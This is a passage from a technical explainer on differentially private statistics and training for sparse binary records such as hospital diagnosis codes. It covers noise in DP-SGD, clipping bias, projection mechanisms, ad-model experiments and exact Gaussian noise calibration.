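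The server estimates the true count by subtracting 4,938 from the total and dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.0125. The division turns the variation of 50 into a standard error of about 4,000 patients, so even the code with 2,000 patients is lost. The standard error as a share of all patients is 40/√n, so reducing it to 0.2%, the average code's frequency, would take about 400 million patients. Without the limit of 20 diagnoses, each bit would get a budget of only 1/10,000, and the standard error in this hospital of 10,000 patients would be a million.

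Phones could report on fewer codes. Duan, Ye and Hu (2022), in *Utility Analysis and Enhancement of LDP Mechanisms in High-Dimensional Space*, analyse schemes in which each person reports on m randomly chosen features and uses a budget of ε/m for each. A phone that reports on one code can use all of ε for it, but the server gets only about one report per code. They also have the server shrink the noisy averages. This made three existing methods more accurate overall in their experiments, but shrinking can't recover information about rare features that the reports don't contain.

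Better methods exist for people who each hold a single item from a long list. *Locally Differentially Private Sparse Vector Aggregation* (2021) explains that repeating such a method for each of a person's k items works poorly because each repetition gets only 1/k of epsilon. The error in a count then grows by a factor of about k√k, or about 89 for 20 diagnoses.

*Differentially Private Numerical Vector Analyses in the Local and Shuffle Model* (2023) tested methods for sparse records on 100,000 simulated users with 4 to 32 non-zero entries each. Its own method had, on average, over 60% less error than the alternatives. But when the number of features doubled from 256 to 512, the error still grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of features. Cutting the hospital's standard error of 4,000 by 60% would still leave an error of 1,600, which is 80 times the average count.

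Most of this loss comes from having every phone protect its own report, which multiplies the error of a single count by about √n, or 100 here. According to *Almost Instance-optimal Clipping for Summation Problems in the Shuffle Model* (2024), a trusted shuffler that mixes everyone's messages before the server sees them reduces that error to about that of a trusted curator. For sparse yes/no records, the error on each count under the paper's shuffling protocol grows mainly with the square root of the largest number of ones in any record, and only logarithmically with the number of features.

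## Why does private training gain so little from sparse data?

In logistic regression, a code's weight affects a prediction only for patients who have that code. Without privacy, training on sparse data takes little computation because each patient's data changes at most 20 weights, whereas DP-SGD changes all 10,000 at every step.

Neural networks that take words, products or place names as input have the same property. One-hot encoding turns a feature with K possible values into K yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1. A multi-hot input, like the hospital's records, can have several 1s. The first layer of such a network is usually an embedding table with one row of trainable numbers for each value, and each active value selects its row. The table's gradient is zero outside the active rows (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large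 Embedding Models*). With one-hot inputs, a batch of 1,000 records changes at most 1,000 rows, while the table may have tens of thousands of rows in a language model and millions in a recommendation system.

### Noise on weights that no record touches

A batch of 100 patients contains at most 2,000 ones, so at least 8,000 of the hospital's 10,000 weights have a gradient of exactly zero. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight, so at least 80% of the noise's squared length falls on weights that the batch contains no information about.

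The hospital can't avoid this noise by skipping the untouched weights. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, warns that the privacy guarantee fails if an optimizer adds noise only where the gradient is non-zero. As with a sparse histogram, the danger is a code that only one patient has. Its weight would move from its starting value only if that patient's record appeared in a batch. Over 10,000 steps with a 1% sample, the record would almost certainly appear, and the change in the weight would reveal that somebody had the code.

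The noise also accumulates. With a noise multiplier of 4, a clipping norm of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves every weight randomly by about 0.004. After 10,000 steps, the weight of a code that no patient has is about 0.4 from zero, and no gradient corrects it. If 10 patients have a code, their records appear about 1,000 times in total during training. If all 10 have 20 diagnoses and were readmitted, their clipped gradients can move the weight by at most 0.22, about half as much as the noise does. A different learning rate would change both movements by the same factor.

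DP-SGD adds as much noise to sparse gradients as to dense ones because clipping depends only on a gradient's length. A gradient with 20 entries of 0.22 and one with 10,000 entries of 0.01 both have a length of about 1, so they have the same sensitivity and need the same noise.

### Lost accuracy and lost speed

Besides reducing accuracy, the noise slows training. In an embedding table with 10 million rows of 64 numbers, a batch of 1,000 one-hot records would normally change at most 64,000 numbers, but DP-SGD has to draw random noise for all 640 million and write the results back to memory. Google's specialised chips have hardware for sparse updates, which doesn't help if every update is dense. When several machines share the training, they also have to send the noise to one another, which *EANA* (2022) identifies as a major cause of the slowdown in large recommendation models.

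Programmers can recover much of the speed without changing the model. A weight that no record touches for 50 steps receives 50 independent random numbers. Their sum has the same distribution as one random number with 50 times the variance, so the program can wait and add a single draw when a record next needs the weight, or when training ends. *LazyDP* (Lim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) redesigned private training of recommendation models to reduce its two bottlenecks, drawing the noise and writing it to memory. On average, it trained 119 times as fast as an existing DP-SGD system and produced mathematically equivalent models. Because the models are equivalent, the method recovers none of the accuracy that private training loses directly.

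Speed can improve accuracy indirectly, though. *How to DP-fy ML* points out that when each step takes less computation, engineers can use larger batches and train for longer with the same computing power.

### Sparse gradients are different from sparse models

Many papers on private learning use "sparse" to describe the model instead of the data. LASSO, the standard method for fitting a sparse model, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. For their review of private linear models, Khanna and colleagues searched the literature for the terms "sparse", "L1" and "L0" and found methods that limit the weights.

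Sparse models often have dense gradients. In a table of gene activity, every patient has a measurement for every gene, so each patient's gradient is non-zero almost everywhere, even if only five genes affect the disease. The hospital's gradients are sparse, with at most 20 non-zero entries each whatever the weights are, but its model may need to be dense because thousands of codes could each affect readmission a little. DP-SGD would give the hospital a dense model anyway, because the noise in the first step makes all 10,000 weights non-zero.

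An accuracy guarantee for a model with 20 non-zero weights doesn't apply to the hospital just because each patient has at most 20 diagnoses. The hospital also can't rely on guarantees that assume all gradients lie near one low-dimensional subspace, because patients with different diagnoses have non-zero gradient entries in different coordinates.

### Why sparse models conflict with privacy

A learning algorithm is stable if removing one training record barely changes its predictions. More exactly, it has uniform stability β if removing any record changes the loss on any possible record by at most β. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that an algorithm can't be both sparse and stable. Their earlier paper, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), has a short proof for LASSO, which goes like this in hospital terms:

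1. List every code twice, in two identical columns. A weight gives the same predictions and costs the same penalty on either copy.
2. Add one patient whose codes appear only in the second set of columns and whose outcome is 0. LASSO can put all its weights on the first copies, which predicts exactly 0 for this patient.
3. Remove the patient. Putting all the weights on the second copies is now equally good, and the model may predict something very different for the removed patient.

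The resulting error can be as large as any that LASSO makes on a table with one copy of each code, and it doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would split each weight evenly between the two copies. Its β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but ridge doesn't set weights to zero. Identical columns are easy to find in wide binary data, because two codes have the same column whenever the same patient is the only one with either code.

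Differential privacy also requires a kind of stability, since one record may change the probability of any output only slightly. LASSO violates this because it always returns the same model for the same table, and one patient can be enough to change that model. A private algorithm has to choose at random. Suppose it picks either copy with 50% probability when the extra patient is absent. With epsilon at 1, and ignoring delta, it must still pick the second copy at least 18% of the time when the patient is present, even though the first copy fits better.

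The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sparse private models, but it implies that choosing their features privately involves some error. Khanna and colleagues call combining sparsity and privacy "a difficult and open problem". The theorem is also a worst-case result. If the same codes would be chosen by a wide margin whichever patient was removed from a table, the choice is stable on that table, and some private selection methods take advantage of this.

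### Averaging sparse records

*Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a better algorithm could gain from sparse gradients. It begins with averages, because each training step needs an average gradient. In the paper's setting, every record has at most s non-zero entries and an L2 length of at most L. For the hospital's yes/no records, s is 20 and L is √20. The error is the L2 distance between the published average and the true one.

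Their main method, the projection mechanism, has three steps:

1. Average the records. The hospital gets 10,000 shares, one for each code.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to every share. Ghazi and colleagues define neighbours by replacement, so the standard deviation is 24 patients, or 0.0024 as a share. (Their general formula gives 43 patients, because it also covers negative entries and uses the looser noise multiplier.)
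3. Publish the closest list to the noisy one whose absolute values add up to at most L√s, which is 20 for the hospital. The lists that meet this limit form an L1 ball.

The true shares always stay within the limit, because nobody has more than 20 diagnoses. If the noisy list exceeds it, the third step moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

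The proof that this works is short. Call the true average a, the noise ξ and the published list p. Since p is the closest point in the ball to a + ξ, and a is also in the ball, the lines from p to a and from p to a + ξ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. In symbols,

(p − a)·(p − a − ξ) ≤ 0, and therefore |p − a|² ≤ (p − a)·ξ.

The absolute values in p and in a each add up to at most L√s, so those in p − a add up to at most 2L√s. The product can't be larger than this total times the largest single noise value:

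|p − a|² ≤ 2L√s · max|ξ|.

The length of the noise grows with √d, but its largest entry grows only with about √(log d). With 10,000 patients and at most 20 ones per record, the errors are:

| Features | Error from noise alone | Guaranteed error after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| 100,000,000 | 24 | 0.74 |

Projection never increases the error, so the smaller number in each row applies. With a million features, the error guaranteed with projection is less than a third of the error from noise alone, but with the hospital's 10,000 features the guarantee is no improvement. The guaranteed error also falls more slowly with more data. It depends on the square root of the noise, so halving it takes four times as many patients, compared with twice as many for noise alone.

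### Three regimes

Ghazi and colleagues also prove lower bounds. Together, the results divide the problem into three regimes. This table leaves out constant factors:

| Amount of data | Range for the hospital's settings | Best possible error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Too little: n below √(s·ln(1/δ))/ε | Below 15 patients | About L, no better than publishing zeros |
| Intermediate | 15 to 7,600 patients | L·(s·ln(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(εn), times at most ln(d/s)^(1/4) |
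| Large: n above d·√(ln(1/δ))/(ε√s) | Above 7,600 patients | L·√(d·ln(1/δ))/(εn) |

In the intermediate regime, the number of features matters only through a logarithm. In the large-data regime, the formula again includes √d and no longer includes s, so sparse records are no easier to average than dense records of the same length. The hospital, with 10,000 patients, is just inside the large-data regime. Its limit of 20 diagnoses still helps because it keeps the records short, but the zeros in most columns give no further advantage in the worst case.

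The hidden constants make the boundary of 7,600 patients uncertain. With the actual noise levels, the projection guarantee beats noise alone only below about 1,500 patients. The hospital is above both figures, though a constant of 2 in the lower bound could move it into the intermediate regime. That would change little, since the two formulas, without constants, give similar errors of 0.17 and 0.15 at this size.

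The worst case can also be misleading for a particular table. Suppose 100 codes have 2,000 patients each and the other 9,900 have none. The projection subtracts about 46 patients from every count, which removes most of the noise on the empty codes and reduces the error from 0.24 to about 0.06. If the 200,000 diagnoses are spread evenly instead, with 20 patients per code, projection reduces the error only to about 0.21, while a list of zeros would have an error of 0.20. The method therefore works well when a few codes account for most of the diagnoses, and it works by setting most rare codes to zero.

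### Why the lower bound is so high

The lower bound comes from combining many small tables that are each hard to average privately. A table with 20 columns and about 15 people is too small to average privately with any useful accuracy, by the tracing argument described earlier. A hospital's patients could fall into groups of 15, each with its own 20 codes that no other group uses. Every record then has at most 20 non-zero entries, but the privacy guarantee applies to each group separately, so any private algorithm makes a large error on a constant fraction of the groups. With K groups, these errors combine to about L/√K in the overall average.

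The 10,000 columns have room for only 500 such groups, and 500 groups of about 15 people make roughly 7,600 patients. Beyond that number, no columns are left for new groups, so extra patients reduce the error in proportion to 1/n. This gives the formula for the large-data regime.

The upper and lower bounds in the intermediate regime differ by a factor of ln(d/s)^(1/4), about 1.6 for the hospital. Ghazi and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is correct, and no later paper seems to have settled the question. The upper bound relies on compressed sensing, which reconstructs a nearly sparse list from a small number of random combinations of its entries. The algorithm adds noise to those combinations instead of to all d entries. For a table as narrow as the hospital's, though, it adds ordinary Gaussian noise to all d entries. Ignoring constants, it would switch to compressed sensing only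 above about five million features.

Sparsity helps more under pure differential privacy, where delta is zero. The error for large datasets falls from L·d/(εn) for dense records to L·√(sd)/(εn) for sparse ones, a factor of 22 for the hospital. Ignoring constants, the sparse error is still higher than the error with delta at 0.00001.

### From averages to training

For convex problems such as logistic regression, Ghazi and colleagues achieve nearly the same rates for training. One of their methods fits the model exactly, with a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty limits how far one record can move the final weights, so adding noise only to those weights is enough for privacy. The extra loss is at most the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries times the largest error in any single weight. Sparse gradients keep that sum to at most L√s, and the largest error grows with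 √(log d), so the bound has no √d factor.

As with averages, this helps only when the table is very wide. Ignoring constants, and before scaling by L and the size of the allowed weights, the sparse formula gives 0.068 for the hospital and the ordinary formula gives 0.034. With a million codes, the sparse formula gives 0.075 and the ordinary one gives 0.34.

Neural networks are harder because their losses aren't convex. Private training then has to estimate gradients at many successive points, and the projection biases each estimate by shrinking every entry. This bias can add up over thousands of steps. Ghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by choosing the batch size at random at each step, with large batches much rarer than small ones. They then combine estimates from the batch and its two halves so that, on average, the result is as accurate as one from the full dataset. Large batches use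 more of the privacy budget, so training stops at an unpredictable time, when the budget runs out.

This method guarantees only that the model reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the loss there may still be high. The gradient's size falls with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For the hospital's settings, the formula gives 0.46, compared with 0.10 for existing methods that ignore sparsity. Nobody has shown that the new rate is the best possible. All of these methods also require s to be known in advance, which is easy for a hospital that sets its own limit but harder for data without one.

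### Other kinds of sparsity

Theoretical error bounds are better when the mean itself is sparse, as in the results of Cai and colleagues. *Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs* (2026) analyses this case under pure privacy, for Gaussian data whose true mean has at most k non-zero entries. The privacy error in each entry is roughly k/(nε) times logarithmic factors, with no factor of √d.

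Under local differential privacy, methods for sparse records have improved by using more of each record. According to *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), earlier methods sampled one of a person's non-zero entries and lost the information in the rest, while several newer methods use all of them.

Sparsity can also help much less with privacy than without it. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of features varies together, so most of its entries are zero if most pairs are unrelated. Without privacy, the number of records needed to estimate such a matrix grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) proves that private algorithms need exponentially more records when each feature is related to only a few others, and calls this "a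 curse of dimensionality specific to DP".

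## What does clipping do to sparse binary records?

Every patient in the training examples so far has had 20 diagnoses. The number varies among real patients, and clipping treats a patient with 4 diagnoses very differently from one with 20.

As before, a patient's gradient is the prediction error (the predicted probability p minus the outcome y) times the record. The squares of a yes/no record's entries add up to s, the number of active features, so the length of the gradient is

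|p − y| · √s.

It makes no difference which codes the patient has or how many columns the table has. This is what happens to two readmitted patients in the first training step, when every prediction is 0.5 and the clipping norm C is 1:

| | Patient with 4 codes | Patient with 20 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient entry at each code | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length of the gradient | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| Entry after clipping | −0.5 | −0.22 |

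The model is equally wrong about both patients, but each of the second patient's diagnoses now moves its weight less than half as far as each of the first's. After clipping, no entry can be larger than C/√s for a patient with s codes. With C = 1, the prediction error is capped at 0.5 for a patient with 4 codes and at 0.22 for one with 20, while a patient with a single code is never clipped. Patients with many codes are often the sickest, so this is one way private training can serve some people worse than others.

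### What a clipped model learns

More training doesn't correct this imbalance, because clipping changes the model that training converges to. Suppose a group of patients all have the same 20 codes, nobody else has any of those codes, and 10% of the group are readmitted. Let p be the model's predicted probability of readmission for this group. This example leaves out the noise. Without clipping, the readmitted patients raise p in proportion to 0.1 × (1 − p), and the others lower it in proportion to 0.9 × p. These effects balance at p = 10%, which is correct. Clipping caps each readmitted patient's error at 0.22, while the other patients' errors are too small to clip. The effects now balance when 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.9 × p, so the model predicts about 2.5%.

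| True readmission rate | Prediction for a group with 1 code | With 4 codes | With 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 33% | 15% |

The predictions for the 4-code groups are also too low, even though clipping did not change those patients' gradients at the start. Once the model predicts a low risk of readmission, a readmitted patient produces an error above 0.5, so clipping shrinks that patient's gradient. Clipping can also cause the model to rank patients in the wrong order. Here, the 4-code group with a 30% risk gets a higher score than the 20-code group with a 40% risk. A larger hospital would have the same problem, because the point where the clipped gradients balance depends only on the proportions of each kind of patient.

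Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, that for logistic regression and similar convex models, the clipped gradients are the exact gradients of a different convex loss. The new loss equals the original where the original's slope is at most C divided by the length of the record, and is a straight line beyond that point. A yes/no record with s codes has length √s, so the point where a patient's loss becomes a straight line depends on their number of codes.

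Song and colleagues measure their accuracy guarantee for clipped training against this new loss. To show how far this loss can be from the original, they constructed a logistic regression problem in which no gradient is longer than 1. Clipping at any C below 1/4 there leaves an extra loss that doesn't shrink as records are added, while the error without clipping falls in proportion to 1/n. The guarantee's error bound grows with the square root of the table's rank (its number of independent columns) instead of √d, which can help with wide data. The hospital's rank could be as high as 10,000, though, so the hospital may not benefit.

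In linear regression, the new loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) and *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) both show that the switch happens when the error reaches the clipping norm divided by the record's Euclidean norm. If the hospital predicted length of stay in days with C = 1, a 20-code patient would change the model's weights by the same amount whether the error was a quarter of a day or ten days.

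Song and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, the clipped gradients are no longer the gradients of any single reasonable loss. They extend the result to neural networks with the usual activation functions.

### Why not use a larger C?

The hospital could avoid clipping altogether by setting C to √20, or 4.47, because the prediction error in logistic regression is always below 1. But the noise grows in proportion to C. With a noise multiplier of 4, these are the gradient entries for the two patients at the start of training:

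| C | Entry for the 4-code patient | Entry for the 20-code patient | Noise on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| 4.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.9 |

Raising C from 0.5 to 1 doubles both patients' entries and the noise, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Between 1 and 2.24, the 20-code patient's entry grows in proportion to the noise, so it becomes no easier to detect. The 4-code patient's entry stays the same while the noise more than doubles. Raising C therefore removes the imbalance between the two patients only by making the shorter record harder to learn from. Above 2.24, both records become harder to learn from, at least until some predictions are wrong by more than 0.5.

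Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, derive the C that gives the smallest squared error in one step's summed gradient. It either equals the length of one of the gradients in the batch or satisfies

C = N·G / (N·N + σ²d),

where G is the sum of the gradients longer than C, N is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1, and σ is the noise multiplier. The term σ²d comes from the noise, so more features or more noise push the best C down.

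Suppose a batch has 1,000 patients, half with 4 codes and half with 20. If the 20-code patients' gradients all point in the same direction, N has a length of 500, G has a length of 1,118, and the best C is about 1.36. If they point in unrelated directions, the formula gives a C below 0.01, but it holds only for values between the lengths of the shortest and longest gradients, so the best C in that range is the lowest, 1. Patients with different diagnoses are closer to the second case, so noise is a bigger problem for the hospital than clipping bias.

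The hospital can't simply plug its own numbers into the formula, because the gradients are private. The formula also takes the gradients as given. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and text models for a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger C often worked better under stronger privacy, the opposite of what the formula suggests. They attribute this to noise changing the gradients themselves. When learning is harder, more examples keep large gradients, and a small C gives those examples too little weight. They recommend tuning C, the batch size and the learning rate together for each task.

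### The first tests on advertising data

*Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (Denison, Ghazi et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply DP-SGD to ad prediction, which many people had considered infeasible at useful levels of privacy. For click prediction, it used a public dataset of about 40 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. Each display has 13 numerical features, 26 categorical features, and a label for whether the user clicked. The model was trained on the earliest 80% of the data and tested on the last 10%. It was a neural network with about 78 million weights, nearly all of them in embedding tables for the categorical features.

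They also trained models on Google's own data to predict whether a click leads to a purchase or other "conversion", and how many conversions follow. This table gives the increase in loss compared with training without privacy:

| Epsilon | Clicks | Conversions | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.11% | 9.99% | 97.04% |
| 1 | 13.58% | 9.51% | 85.71% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 8.55% | 68.19% |
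| 5 | 7.40% | 7.84% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 6.27% | 7.28% | 60.64% |
| 30 | 5.67% | 6.45% | 46.00% |
| 50 | 5.56% | 5.84% | 41.20% |

For the first two tasks, the loss is 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The click model's AUC was 0.806 without privacy and, according to the table, 0.774 at an epsilon of 0.5, though the paper's text gives a slightly different loss increase for this setting, 15.8%. The third column isn't comparable with the other two because it uses a Poisson loss without its constant term, so its percentages depend on a baseline that Denison and colleagues kept confidential.

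The click model still lost 5.56% at an epsilon of 50, which gives almost no formal protection. Noise probably doesn't explain all of that loss. Some of it may come from clipping, and some from the switch to a simpler optimizer, which worked better than the non-private settings once there was noise.

In an earlier round of experiments, Denison and colleagues varied the clipping norm with batches of 1,024 examples. The click model's AUC was:

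| Epsilon | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.697 |
| 8 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.747 |

With C = 1, relaxing epsilon from 0.5 to 8 barely helped, so something other than noise was limiting accuracy. With C = 30 and epsilon = 0.5, the model learned nothing. Training with batches of 16,384 examples and 64 passes over the data instead of 8 raised the AUC to 0.774 at the same C and epsilon, because a larger batch dilutes the noise.

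Stronger privacy favoured a smaller C in these results, which seems to contradict the findings of Rehn and colleagues. The difference may come from the learning rate. Denison and colleagues kept it fixed, so a C of 30 put 30 times as much noise in every update as a C of 1, while a C of 1 made the steps small. Rehn and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting.

Averaging a few examples' gradients before clipping also helped. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average is shorter and clipping removes less of it. But one record can then change the whole group's clipped gradient, so the noise has to grow in proportion to the group size, and accuracy fell when the groups were too large.

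The study doesn't test the bias against records with many active features, because each display has a value for the same 26 categorical features and so every record has the same number of ones after one-hot encoding. The AUC would also not reflect some of the damage, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model turned every 10% risk into 2.5% and every 40% risk into 15%, its AUC would be unchanged. In *CriteoPrivateAds*, Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025) argue that the AUC is less relevant for models that set advertising bids, which above all need accurate probabilities.

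The privacy guarantee applies to each ad display, not each person, and the epsilon doesn't include the privacy lost by trying different settings on the private data.

### Newer results on ad data

More recent papers mostly examine other parts of private training. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out that programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but calculate epsilon as if each record had joined each batch independently at random. The true epsilon can be much larger. Chua and colleagues instead assign each record to one random batch in each pass over the data. On Criteo's click data and a second dataset of 16 million search-ad records, their method was about as accurate as shuffling at the noise levels people use in practice, and its privacy guarantee was much better. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) likewise found that shuffled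 and independently sampled batches gave similar accuracy at the same noise level. The sampling method therefore affects the true epsilon more than the accuracy.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a model closer to the hospital's, a logistic regression on Criteo's one-hot features. Treating the numerical features as public and protecting only the categorical ones improved accuracy, but less than a similar relaxation did on shopping data. Sebbar and colleagues have since released a larger dataset with 100 million ad displays and more than 100 features. They suggest training on it with DP-SGD but report results only for models trained without differential privacy.

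### Letting C change during training

A widely used method sets C to a quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, and privately re-estimates it throughout training. C can then adjust as the gradients grow or shrink, and the hospital doesn't have to guess a fixed value. But *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), in a chapter based on work by Egor Shulgin and Peter Richtárik, proves that training with a quantile has a bias problem similar to that of a fixed C, and that a suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size can reduce it.

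Rehn and colleagues warn that the method can also set a poor clipping threshold when the gradient lengths form two clusters, which they say is common under strong privacy. The gradient lengths in the batch of 4-code and 20-code patients start out in two such clusters. Any quantile below one half gives C = 1 and any quantile above it gives C = 2.24, so a little noise could move the median from one value to the other.

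### Normalising every gradient

Another option is to scale every gradient to about the same length, which removes the need to choose C. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes one version, automatic clipping, which divides each gradient by its length plus a small constant r. This is equivalent to using an extremely small C and a larger learning rate.

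Clipping makes the bias worse for sparse binary records. A patient the model predicts well now affects the update almost as much as one it predicts badly, so predictions shift toward the majority outcome. For the 20-code group with a 10% readmission rate and r = 0.01, the updates from readmitted and non-readmitted patients cancel at a predicted rate of about 0.03%. Real training would move toward that rate but stop long before reaching it.

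A variant called DP-PSAC scales up very small gradients less. Automatic clipping with r = 0.01 multiplies a gradient of length 0.01 by 50, while DP-PSAC multiplies it by about 2.

Normalising has made little difference to accuracy in experiments on images. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) re-ran automatic clipping three times on each of two image datasets. It reached 98.14% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.15% for ordinary clipping, and 86.72% on pictures of clothing, compared with 86.65%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the practical benefit of automatic clipping is one fewer setting to tune.

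The proofs for these methods also allow for some error. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) compares the remaining clipping bias in four convergence analyses, including its own for normalised gradients. In three of them, the bias grows as gradients vary more between records. Gradients vary a lot between sparse records, since two patients with no codes in common have gradients that don't overlap.

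Instead of normalising the gradients, the hospital could divide each record by √s before training. The gradient's length is then |p − y|, which is always below 1, so clipping at C = 1 never changes it, and the 20-code group's prediction converges to the correct 10%. However, the model then assumes that each diagnosis matters less in patients who have many. The 20-code patient's gradient entries also start at 0.11 instead of 0.22, while the noise stays the same.

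### A different limit for each weight

Ordinary clipping applies one limit to the whole gradient and adds equal noise to every coordinate. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) loosens the limit for weights whose gradients are typically large. It multiplies each coordinate by a factor, clips, adds equal noise, and undoes the scaling. For a fixed total noise variance, the factor that minimises the paper's bound on the clipping bias is proportional to one over the square root of the coordinate's typical size. This is close to the milder rescaling in *PLAN*, described earlier for averages.

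If the prediction errors are similar, a code with 10 patients has a typical gradient about 14 times smaller than a code with 2,000 patients, so its weight gets noise with a standard deviation about 3.8 times smaller.

Rare codes are hard to identify. The method estimates the typical sizes from the noisy gradients released in earlier steps, which uses no extra privacy budget, and subtracts the known contribution of the noise. For a code with 10 patients, almost all of what remains is likely to be estimation error. The proof that this shape is optimal requires the gradients to vary in every direction, and this condition fails for any code that no patient has. The convergence proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, the gradients' variance is bounded and no coordinate's clipping factor gets too close to zero.

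On nine image and text tasks, none of which had sparse binary inputs, the method beat ordinary clipping by 0.06 to 1.3 percentage points. Automatic clipping and DP-PSAC both stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary clipping on the same tasks.

Per-layer clipping is a coarser version for neural networks that gives each layer its own limit. It can stop a layer with large gradients from using up the whole allowance, but the limits combine, so ten layers with a limit of 1 each have a joint sensitivity of √10, or about 3.2. Per-layer clipping wouldn't help the hospital's logistic regression, which has only one layer.

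Error feedback tries to remove the bias itself by keeping track of what clipping has cut off and adding some of it back in later steps. According to Rehn and colleagues, this results in more noise. The tradeoff may be worthwhile with a very large dataset and a loose epsilon, but with a dataset the size of the hospital's, noise is already a bigger problem than bias.

### Limiting the ones in each record

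The hospital could also shorten the records before training. If it keeps at most 4 codes per patient, a 20-code patient's gradient has a length of 1 before clipping, and each remaining code contributes its full 0.5, but the other 16 contribute nothing. If the hospital chooses the codes at random, each has a one-in-five chance of being kept and contributes 0.1 on average, less than the 0.22 it would contribute if the full record were clipped. Shortening records helps a model more if the hospital can tell from published research which codes matter, since using that research doesn't consume any of the privacy budget.

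Clipping's effect on published counts depends on how many patients exceed the limit. Suppose 9,900 patients have at most 5 codes and the other 100 have 20. Lowering the limit from 20 to 5 halves the noise on each count, from about 17 patients to about 8. It also deletes 1,500 diagnoses, an average of 0.15 per code, although a code that all 100 of those patients share could lose far more. If all 10,000 patients have 20 codes, the same limit deletes three quarters of the diagnoses. The average count drops from 20 to 5, and this bias of 15 is larger than the reduction in noise.

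The hospital needs to choose the limit privately, because a limit picked by looking at the records could reveal something about the patient with the most codes. *Almost Instance-optimal Clipping for Summation Problems in the Shuffle Model* chooses the limit and computes the total in one round. The method groups records by their number of ones (1, 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on) and computes a total for each group, adding noise scaled to the largest size in that group's range. Each patient is in only one group, so all the totals together use no more of the privacy budget than one would. The noisy totals are enough to pick a suitable limit, and the error depends mainly on the longest record in the table instead of the longest one possible.

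## How much accuracy can better noise calibration recover?

Once clipping has limited how far one record can move a sum, the noise multiplier sets how much noise the hospital adds. The smallest multiplier that meets the guarantee depends on epsilon, delta, the share of records sampled at each step and the number of steps. Many standard formulas give a larger multiplier, so the hospital adds more noise than the guarantee requires. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a software library for private training, calls the accuracy gained from a tighter calculation "free", because the algorithm and the guarantee stay the same.

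### A single release

The textbook formula gave the hospital a multiplier of 4.84, and the exact calculation gave 3.73. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) explain the difference through the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the published output is with a given patient in the table than without them.

The textbook proof requires the privacy loss to exceed epsilon with a probability of at most delta. That is enough for differential privacy but more than it demands, because outputs with a high loss can also occur when the patient is absent, and the definition allows for them. The exact condition for a noise multiplier σ is

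Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first term is the probability of a high-loss output when the patient is in the table. The second is e^ε times the probability of the same outputs when the patient is not. At σ = 3.73 the first term is about 0.00016, which is 16 times the hospital's delta, but the second is about 0.00015, and the difference is exactly delta.

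The textbook proof also replaces the normal distribution's tail with a simpler upper bound, which costs a little more noise:

| Calculation | Noise multiplier | Noise on each code's count |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 4.84 | 21.7 patients |
| Same requirement, exact tail | 4.38 | 19.6 patients |
| Exact condition | 3.73 | 16.7 patients |

The exact condition has no closed-form solution for σ, but binary search finds the value. Calibrating with this value removes 23% of the noise here, and more than a third at an epsilon of 0.1. The textbook formula is unsafe at large epsilons. At an epsilon of 50, which some of the advertising experiments use, it gives a multiplier of 0.097, while Balle and Wang prove that any multiplier below 0.1 breaks the privacy guarantee.

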